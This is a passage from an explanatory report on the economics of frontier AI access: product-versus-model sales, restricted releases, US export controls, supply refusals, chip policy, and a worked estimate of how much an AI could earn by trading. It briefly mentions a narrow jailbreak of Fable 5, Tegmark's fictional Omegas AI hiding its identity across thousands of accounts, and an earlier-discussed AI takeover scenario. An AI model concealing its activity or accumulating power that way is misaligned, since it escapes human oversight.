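A developer can also stop selling direct access to its model and instead sell finished products built on it, such as a programming tool. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, argues that the best choice depends on the developer's lead. A developer with a long lead and at most one close rival should sell its model at a high markup. If several developers are about equal, the price of models will fall, and they should sell products. A developer with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic had at the time, might do best to keep its newest model for its own products, which competitors using older models could not match.

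Developers have already entered their customers' markets. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Design, while OpenAI has put its own programming tool, Codex, into ChatGPT. Anthropic also offers ready-made agents, controls for managing them and engineers who install them at a customer's offices, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Customers can also become competitors. The Effective Altruism Forum essay gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool that runs on frontier models, records which suggestions programmers prefer and trains its own models on that data.

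So far, Anthropic has sold both Claude Code and access to the models behind it. If it withheld its best models, it would lose much of the income from selling access. Big Technology acknowledges that such a move would probably destroy the revenue AI developers get from other companies' software, just as the developers were preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea that week, saying he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands and calling concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing."

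Safety concerns could lead developers to the same arrangement. In November, Axios reported that insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option was to offer the most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That would be close to what Big Technology described, even if profit were not the motive. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

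### Whether competition leaves any profit

If several developers have nearly identical systems, competition could eliminate most of the profit from selling access to them. Some people expect profits to shrink further as AI takes over AI research. Because developers use similar chips and data, their AI systems would probably find similar improvements, and customers would have little reason to prefer one model to another. Developers could then earn extra profit only from advantages their rivals lacked, such as private data or cheaper computing.

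Prices in 2026 support part of this argument. Morningstar measured a 97 percent fall in the price of AI, from $17 to 50 cents. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that the price of Claude Opus fell 20 percent in September. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sells Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a customer who finds Claude too expensive does not have to wait long for a substitute.

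Many customers have already switched to open-weight models. On Vercel, these models handled 13 percent of the text in April and more than half four months later. Observer argues that several models can do most office work equally well, so customers choose the cheapest.

Lower prices have not yet eliminated the developers' margins, because their costs have fallen too. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic spent 251 percent of its revenue on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026. It made an operating profit of just under $1 billion in that second quarter. In the third, its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent, according to a Bloomberg figure that Mowshowitz cites. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, which may be why PYMNTS reported an operating loss for the same quarter. Customers also buy much more when the price falls. Morningstar analyst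 Malik Ahmed Khan said that even a 90 percent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace.

The evidence shows that competition is strong and profits are thin, but that products still differ. Anthropic receives most of the spending on Vercel, which would not happen if customers saw no difference between Claude and a cheap open-weight model. Competition also limits the profits from internal use. A developer that started an accounting firm would soon face other accounting firms with equally good AI, either bought from a rival developer or downloaded.

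### What happens if nobody sells

Developers might all earn more if none of them sold access. Suppose that five developers have equally good customer-service AI and each makes $6 billion a year from its own call centers. Each has a reason to sell access before the others do, because the first seller could make up to $20 billion at first, as in the worked example. Its customers would no longer need the other developers' call centers, so the other four would lose business and have to start selling too. Prices would then fall, and all five might end up earning less than before.

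Fear of a price war could, in theory, stop AI developers from selling access. If a developer had to spend $1 billion to start selling and expected the others to follow immediately, it might decide not to sell. But the others would also have to spend $1 billion each to follow, and the first seller might still keep many of its customers. ChatGPT kept a large lead in users long after rivals offered models that were just as good.

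All of the developers would have to refrain from selling access, including the weakest, which has the least to lose. A developer whose own businesses are failing gains by selling to its competitors' customers, and one that earns its money elsewhere can give its model away. Big Technology counted five to seven potential leaders in July, and described the AI projects of Google, Meta and SpaceX as insensitive to profit. It would be very hard to keep so many companies from selling.

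This check fails if one developer is far ahead, because the others have nothing as good to sell. If the leader's AI were two years ahead, its rivals' AI might still handle customer-service calls, so the leader could not dominate that business just by refusing to sell. But that AI would be much less useful to a firm trading against the leader or racing the leader to patent the same invention. The leader could also sell its own older models at a high price and spend the money on extending its lead.

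Open-weight models may be more than four months behind, since outsiders cannot compare them with unreleased models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between released and unreleased models to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he points out that a release requires safeguards, legal work, arrangements with cloud companies and training the model in skills that the developer does not need for its own research. This work takes time away from building the next model, which could be worth far more than the sales. If AI progress also speeds up, the same delay will leave customers with a relatively weaker model. Patel proposes requiring developers to make a model public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor.

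An example from OpenAI suggests that even a short period of exclusive use is valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, said that the Astra model was probably the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said it had made his team so productive that they moved some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) describes companies that use a model before releasing it as living in the future for a while. Sottiaux had an interest in praising the model, which OpenAI had just begun to sell.

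OpenAI used Astra to improve its own software and then released it. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each kept a frontier model from most customers at some point in 2026. This is not evidence that they used those models to enter unrelated industries. For now, the clearest commercial reason to keep a model is to build better AI products with it.

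### DeepTick

DeepMind considered one of those unrelated industries in late 2015, when it began talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, about using AI to trade, according to people familiar with the project who spoke to reporters in November 2025. At a meeting in London, Demis Hassabis, who then led DeepMind, compared the laboratory to the Apollo program and said that it would first solve intelligence and then everything else. One of these people said that talk of markets sounded "grubby" after that.

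DeepMind and BlackRock nevertheless planned a joint project called DeepTick. DeepMind later continued without BlackRock and assigned more than 20 researchers and engineers to the work, under Joe Fenton, a product manager with a background in physics and corporate finance. The AI sometimes beat the market in simulations, but this was a weak test because simulated trades do not move real prices and researchers can adjust a system until it does well on past data.

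Former employees said that financial markets had proved difficult even for AI. Three people also said that Hassabis was more interested in other projects, and one recalled that the work "fizzled out." The project may have ended for either reason, so its end doesn't show whether a leading AI laboratory could have beaten the market.

An AI developer's staff may value other work above making money. DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and released it free to scientists. A company that cared only about profit might not have done so. AlphaFold earned DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and a colleague a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it has never been a significant source of revenue for Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. Hassabis had also turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18, according to the published description of Mallaby's biography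 of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng. The fund uses machine learning to choose its trades, and it bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. In 2023, it set up DeepSeek as a separate company to work toward AGI and paid for the research itself.

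DeepSeek published the parameters of its models, although its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, seemed well placed to keep them for its own use. High-Flyer already had the capital, data, licences and staff to trade with a better AI. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of reasoning and cost much less to use. Alarmed investors sold Nvidia shares, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

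Liang had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, since competitors catch up anyway, and that publishing research helps attract talented people. DeepSeek also had few paying customers, so it had less income to lose from publishing than OpenAI did, and it had a hedge fund to support it.

High-Flyer did not publish the systems that choose its trades. A rival that copied them would compete for the same profits, but millions of people could use R1 to write programs or solve mathematics problems without reducing the fund's returns.

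## How firms and governments decide who gets access

A developer that sells access to an AI system can choose who may buy it, what buyers pay and which of its abilities they can use. A company that owns data centers can also refuse to rent them out, and a government can forbid a sale. These decisions affect how long a leading developer stays ahead and who shares in the benefits.

### Price and rationed computing power

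The simplest way for a developer to limit access is through price, which excludes people who cannot pay. Anthropic's Max subscription, at $200 a month, costs $2,400 a year, about a sixth of average annual world output per person. Price does little to keep out rival developers, who are often the richest customers.

Developers also ration computing power, which they need to serve customers and to build new models. On April 4, Anthropic stopped customers from running third-party agent tools, such as OpenClaw, on their Claude subscriptions. According to the blogger universalamateur (2026), a $200 subscription had been supplying some of these tools with $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing a month. The blogger saw the change as a way of steering customers toward Anthropic's own channels. That may be right, but losses that large would have given the company a reason to act anyway.

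Developers can face rationing too. Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). That is about 22 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, and SpaceX owns the competing Grok models. SpaceX could hurt Anthropic by ending the deal, but it would lose $15 billion a year.

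Economists call it "foreclosure" when a firm uses a scarce input to shut out rivals. Foreclosure is difficult when rivals can buy the input elsewhere. Akimitsu calculated a concentration score of 1,410 for the cloud platforms that host most large training runs, roughly the score for seven equal firms. Anthropic could therefore look for another cloud supplier, if one had spare capacity.

### Restricted release

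A developer can restrict a release by giving the full model to a few chosen customers or by giving everyone a version with some abilities blocked, and Anthropic has done both.

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker who finds such a flaw first can use it to break into computers before anyone fixes it. The company therefore offered the model only to organizations it invited to its Project Glasswing program. These included Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

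People outside the program also benefited, since a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, but they did not get the model's help with programming or research. The blogger universalamateur accepts the security reason but says the restriction was also good business, because it gave Anthropic a monopoly on the most powerful abilities. universalamateur predicts a two-tier market in which companies close to a developer get its newest model and access to its engineers, while everyone else buys last year's model.

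Parts of that market already existed. Accenture and Deloitte had agreed to train or certify a total of 45,000 staff on Claude, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were talking to private equity firms about joint ventures that would send engineers into the companies those firms own. But most customers didn't have to wait a year for the better model, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

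Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that these new safeguards made Fable 5's broad release possible.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on September 3. It had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI planned to expand access and loosen these limits through its Daybreak program, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*,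 2026).

Programs that restrict a model to approved users give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. They also favor established companies. A large security firm can prove who it is and sell services based on the restricted model, while an independent researcher who finds flaws for a living may lack the contacts and credentials to get access.

### When the US government chose the customers

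On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

The US Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were the first known US use of such controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Export controls can apply inside the United States because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, wherever the foreigner is. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs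 a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the legal basis included a 2018 law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. A trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found one in Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration had found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

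Anthropic also distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, developers could release almost no models. The company was defending its own product, but its argument about the wider industry doesn't depend on trusting its tests, since no developer claims perfect safeguards.

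The government lifted the controls in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A limited group |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Selected US companies and government agencies |
| July 1 | The public | Vetted US organizations |

On June 26, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. For a time, the government decided which customers could have an American company's best model. Before Commerce lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and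 Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Neither side explained what technical changes, if any, had satisfied officials.

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court before the June order. In March, after contract talks with the Pentagon collapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation usually meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence that the June order was not a punishment for Anthropic. OpenAI complied, first offering the model in preview to partners the administration had approved, but said that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default."

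### Refusing to supply a rival

A developer can also refuse to sell to a particular company. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the programming tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

OpenAI faced a similar situation when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another programming tool, in mid-August 2026. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. On August 28, it announced that Cursor would lose access to its models on November 12 and would get no future ones, including Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk took it over, and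 Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI.

The people most affected were programmers who liked using OpenAI's models in Cursor. They could have moved to OpenAI's own tool, Codex, or chosen another developer's model in Cursor. The second option limited how much OpenAI could hurt SpaceX by refusing to supply it, and meant OpenAI would lose sales if it refused.

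OpenAI did not cut Cursor off in the end. On November 12, it extended access without setting a new deadline, and on December 2 it announced an agreement to keep supplying the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. The tool now also gets Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The companies did not disclose the price.

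OpenAI did not say why it had changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats two guesses from TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would rent SpaceX's data centers, as Anthropic does. Neither company has confirmed these guesses.

### Contract terms against copying

A developer can learn from a competitor's model without stealing its parameters. In a process called distillation, it sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model is not an exact copy, but it can acquire some of the original's skills without all the work that went into them. xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service against distillation while imposing similar terms on its own customers.

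These terms protect the developer that spent money on the original model. They shut out competing developers and may also restrict customers who want to train their own smaller models. The terms help explain OpenAI's concern about Cursor. A programming tool has access to both its users' questions and the model's answers, and SpaceX would own both Cursor and a developer of competing models.

A contract is hard to enforce against someone who signs up under a false name. Anthropic told the US Senate that people tied to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held 28.8 million conversations through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to ComplianceHub's *BIS Export Settlements Hit a Weekly Cadence, From Lambda Research to Plexon* (2026). This is a competitor's accusation, not a court's finding. If the figures are right, each account averaged about 1,150 conversations, which might not stand out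 from a busy customer's use.

Developers also rely on monitoring. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and these records could also help it notice competitors copying the model's answers. The surest protection is to deny competitors access altogether, so a restricted release meant to stop hackers also slows down imitators.

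### Chinese customers and American chips

Anthropic does not sell its models in China. In September 2025, it extended this ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned by companies based in China or another country it does not serve. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer be a customer. The announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, cited a security risk, that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with intelligence services, and a competitive one, that they could use Claude to improve competing AI systems.

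The US government concentrates on chips. Sastry and colleagues, cited by Akimitsu, argue that computing hardware is easier to control than other parts of AI because officials can detect and count it, sellers can withhold it, and only a few companies make it. In December 2025, President Trump said he would relax the 2022 export restrictions and let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is a powerful chip, though now two generations behind Nvidia's best.

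The rule that followed in January 2026 let officials review each sale individually instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

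The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to buy Nvidia chips. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000, or 1 million in total. To sell them the full million, Nvidia would have had to ship at least 2 million chips to American customers.

The Chinese government then imposed its own limits because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that the government approved imports one case at a time and required companies to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

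Not all American officials wanted to hold back sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. He argued publicly that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had warned that a ban would help the company's Chinese competitors.

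On November 16, the United States tightened its policy again, moving to stop foreign data centers from buying advanced American chips if they planned to let Chinese companies use them remotely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Companies that could not bring the chips into China had been able to rent them abroad instead. The next day, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

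Chinese chipmakers gain from these restrictions because they face less competition, and American AI developers gain because their Chinese rivals have less computing power. Nvidia may lose little as long as it has more orders than chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected the November rules to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue the following year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rules would not affect its total revenue because of its backlog of orders.

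### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up most of its control over who uses the model. It cannot switch off a copy on a competitor's or criminal's computer, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A licence can forbid some uses. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission before using the model. But a licence is no easier to enforce against an anonymous user than a ban on copying outputs.

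An open model gives customers an alternative if a developer raises its price or cuts them off. Cloud companies can rent out the open model without sharing the revenue with its developer, and other developers can study and improve it. People without suitable hardware still need to pay someone to run it, so Akimitsu, citing work by Widder and colleagues, warns that talk of open models can hide how few companies control the chips and data centers.

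Open-weight models also make it harder for a government to restrict closed ones. Critics of the June order said switching off Fable 5 gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks and probably made little difference, but a permanent ban on foreign sales would give many foreign customers a reason to switch to open-weight models.

### Telling security from commercial motives

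A restriction can make a model safer and also make its developer richer. To separate the safety motive from the profit motive, it helps to ask whether the restriction applies to dangerous users or to the developer's competitors, whether it ends when the safeguards improve, and whether the developer itself profits from the ability it withholds.

The restrictions on Claude Mythos mostly matched the danger it posed. Project Glasswing included Google, which makes the competing Gemini models, and Microsoft, which makes its own AI models. Once Anthropic had better safeguards, it released the model to the public and blocked mainly the abilities that worried it. This is what a company concerned about security would do. However, Google also invests in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so its inclusion is weaker evidence of a security motive than an ordinary competitor's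 would be. Anthropic also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

It is less clear whether Anthropic profited from the abilities it withheld. The government named Anthropic's foreign employees both in its June 12 order and when it eased the order two weeks later, which suggests that staff were working with Mythos 5. They would have needed to use it to test its safeguards. If they also used it to build the next model, the company gained a commercial advantage over customers who could use only Fable 5. We can't tell from their access alone how much time they spent on each.

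The Cursor decision seems more commercial, but OpenAI also had reason to distrust the customer. OpenAI announced its plan to withdraw its models soon after one of Musk's companies acquired Cursor, although the tool itself had not become more dangerous. OpenAI sells a competing tool, which its staff had used Astra to improve before the model's general release. But OpenAI does not refuse every rival, since it also sells Astra through the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon, which develop competing models. Musk's companies, however, had a record of breaking OpenAI's terms.

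The way the dispute ended doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI says it obtained stronger protections and improved its own safeguards, as it would if security had been the problem. But it extended Cursor's access on November 12, nearly three weeks before it announced the agreement. It may have been close to a deal by then, or it may have decided that it needed the revenue. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the new protections are and what SpaceX agreed to pay.

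A firm that restricts access for security reasons may be protecting the public or its own investment. OpenAI was concerned with public safety if it wanted to stop Cursor's owner from helping hackers, but was mainly protecting its investment if it wanted to stop xAI from copying Astra. Copying can still be a safety problem, because the copy may have the original's hacking skills without its safeguards.

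### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that can build a frontier model. In June, a week after the order against Fable 5, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that these countries will by default bear the risks of AI and miss most of the benefits. AI will disrupt their labor markets and help criminals attack their computers whether or not they have a developer. The profits will go mainly to American companies, and decisions about access will be made in Washington and San Francisco.

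Leicht expects the gap to grow. Developers use their best models to build better ones, spend their revenue on more computing, and restrict what competitors can see. Competitors have kept up partly by copying the outputs of the leading models, which is harder when developers don't release those models. Eventually, he says, a country that depends on American AI may be unable to refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases, even if its people are richer than before. Akimitsu traces this kind of argument to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large country can turn a smaller trading partner's dependence into political power.

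The most common reply is that suppliers compete, so if one charges too much or withdraws, its customers can go to another. About a dozen companies provide the frontier models people use, prices have fallen steeply, and a country can download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the frontier. Developers also want foreign customers. Anthropic, for example, has arranged for Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, to give 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries access to Claude.

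Events in June weakened this reply by showing that a dozen suppliers provide less protection if most of them answer to the same government. In a single evening, the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, and within two weeks OpenAI was limiting its newest model at the government's request. When Mythos 5 returned, only US organizations could use it. But foreign customers never lost access to Anthropic's older models, and they got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks.

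Whether an older model is good enough depends on what a country needs it for. Leicht concedes that a few months' delay may not matter much if a new material takes two years to reach production. The same delay could matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have a better model than its defenders. Faster manufacturing would also make the newest models more valuable, because a company that made a discovery first could patent it or start improving the product sooner.

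Leicht would prefer countries to make themselves useful to American developers. They could offer to build data centers quickly in return for a promise that any model on sale in the United States will be on sale to them too. He wants countries to make these deals with companies instead of the US government, so that the companies have an investment to protect and a reason to lobby against restrictions. Events in June support this only in part. Anthropic obeyed the order before negotiating to restore access, and a contract with a foreign government would not have allowed it to disobey.

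Some countries also make products the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two of the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips require, are South Korean. Leicht urges governments to screen foreign purchases of such companies and to keep their factories modern enough to work closely with AI. This advice is much less useful to a country such as Kenya or Bolivia, which makes neither chips nor the machinery for them.

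The most ambitious option is for a group of countries to build a frontier model themselves. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, rising by roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. That is $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026. A group including the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia could afford it.

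Besides money, the project would need about 3 million advanced chips, most likely from Nvidia, and probably American programming tools to get started. The United States could withhold both, or retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence. Leicht suggests that the group could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment and memory in return. He doubts that governments will take the risk, especially for a project with no clear customers.

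Open-weight models are cheaper, and nobody can recall them after a country has downloaded them. A country could keep a recent one on its own computers in case a foreign supplier cut off its access. It would still need enough chips to run the model for its hospitals, banks and government offices, and it would depend on a foreign developer to publish each new version.

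## How much an AI could earn by trading

Trading gives a developer one of the strongest reasons to keep an AI to itself, because a trading advantage loses value when others share it. In VentureBeat, Alston Ghafourifar, who runs an AI company, described an extreme case in which a single system would combine near-perfect forecasts of interest rates, inflation and company earnings to predict the price of almost anything investors trade. If one investor owned that system, he wrote, the result would be a "stock market singularity."

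To profit from a forecast, however, the owner has to find people to trade with and has to buy before the price rises or sell before it falls.

### From forecast to edge

A forecast helps a trader only if it is better than what the market already expects. If everyone knows that a company's sales will double, its share price already reflects this. A trader's edge, also called alpha, is the expected return beyond the normal reward for risk. Someone who buys a broad selection of shares and gains 12 percent when the whole market does has no edge.

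Suppose a share rises or falls by 2 percent each day with equal probability, and an AI predicts the direction correctly 62.5 percent of the time. It gains 2 percent on 62.5 percent of its trades and loses 2 percent on the rest, so its average gain, or edge, is 0.5 percent per trade. An AI that was always right would have an edge of 2 percent.

Successful traders can manage with far less. *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman's history of the investment company Renaissance Technologies, quotes the company's former co-chief executive Robert Mercer as saying that it was right on about 50.75 percent of its trades. With price moves of 2 percent, that would be an edge of only 0.03 percent per trade. A company with such a small edge has to make a huge number of trades so that good and bad luck nearly cancel out.

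### Market impact

At any moment, sellers offer only a limited number of shares at the lowest price. A buyer who wants more has to pay the next price up. Other traders may also notice the buying and raise their prices in case the buyer knows something they don't. When a trader's own orders move the price against them, the effect is called market impact. Large investors try to reduce it by splitting an order into many small ones and spreading them over hours or days.

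Researchers have found that the average impact of such an order roughly follows a square-root law:

impact = cσ√(Q/V)

Here Q is the number of shares in the whole order, V is the total number of the company's shares traded in a day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price movement), and c is a constant near one. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. Since this larger price movement applies to four times as many shares, it costs the trader eight times as much in total.

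The best evidence comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which examined all frequently traded shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between 2012 and 2019, using records that track individual traders. Sato and Kanazawa estimated the power of Q/V that best fit each share, rather than assuming a square root, which is a power of 0.5. The average was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a small bias in their method. The average value of c was 0.84.

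In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) found that the law also fit trading in Apple shares better than a straight line. His estimate of c was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. This value is less certain than the Japanese one because his data did not identify traders, so he had to infer which small orders belonged together.

The law holds only for orders within a certain range of sizes. In *Co-impact* (2018), Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues studied 7.7 million orders that institutional investors placed in US shares between 2007 and 2010. The law worked fairly well for orders between 0.1 and 10 percent of a day's volume, but for somewhat smaller orders, impact was closer to proportional to size. *Order flow and price formation* (2021), a review of the research, puts the lower limit at about 0.05 percent. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*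 (2021) adds that, for the law to hold, the trader must execute the order neither too fast nor too slowly.

Price impact stopped rising with order size above 10 percent of daily volume, and may even have fallen. This doesn't mean that very large orders are cheap, because investors may buy more when a price is already falling for other reasons, which hides the effect of their buying. Bucci and colleagues therefore ignored these orders in the rest of their analysis.

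The same study found that a share's price responds to the total of all orders in that share, however many investors place them. An AI that split its purchases among thousands of accounts, as Tegmark's Omegas did with their work on Mechanical Turk, might hide its identity but would move the price just as much.

### The most profitable order

Suppose an AI has an edge of 0.5 percent in a share with a daily volatility of 2 percent, and c is 1. Treat the square-root law as giving the average extra cost of each dollar traded. If e is the edge, then:

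profit = Q × (e − cσ√(Q/V))

A larger order earns the edge on more shares but raises the cost of every share. Profit is highest when e = 1.5cσ√(Q/V), or Q/V = (2e/3cσ)². In this example, that is (0.01/0.06)², or about 2.8 percent of daily volume. If traders exchange $1 billion of the share each day, the AI should buy about $28 million worth. Its forecast is then worth about $139,000, and market impact costs about $93,000, which leaves a profit of about $46,000.

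If the edge doubles, the best order becomes four times as large, or 11.1 percent of daily volume. The AI also keeps twice as much per dollar traded, so its profit is eight times as high, or about $370,000. An order of this size is just outside the range in which Bucci and colleagues found the law worked well.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumptions. With the Japanese average of 0.84 for c, the profit would be about 42 percent higher. If the law describes how far the price has moved by the end of the order, the average cost is two-thirds as much and the profit is 2.25 times as high. In both cases, doubling the edge still multiplies profit by eight as long as the law holds.

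The capacity of a trading strategy is the amount of money it can handle before market impact eliminates its edge. In the original example, this happens at 6.25 percent of daily volume, or $62.5 million, where the AI would earn nothing despite predicting the price correctly on average. Capacity is much smaller in markets with little trading. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, Annanay Kapila, who runs a derivatives exchange, pointed out that it is hard to use much money in prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections.

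### The largest possible profit

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what an AI could earn from all the world's shares. Suppose that investors trade $1 trillion of shares a day, which is about the right order of magnitude, that every share has a volatility of 2 percent, and that the AI can make a new forecast for each share on each of the year's 250 trading days.

| Correct forecasts | Edge | Best order, as a share of daily volume | Profit in a year | Share of world output projected for 2026 |
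|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% | $12 billion | 0.01% |
| 75% | 1% | 11% | $93 billion | 0.07% |
| 100% | 2% | 44% | $741 billion | 0.6% |

An AI that was right every day about every share would earn about $741 billion a year, roughly what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026. The takeover considered earlier was a tenth of world output, which is about 17 times as much. Trading bonds, currencies and derivatives as well might multiply the AI's earnings several times. But the estimate could also be too high, because the last row applies the law to orders more than four times as large as those for which it has support, and assumes that other investors would keep trading normally while losing this much to the AI.

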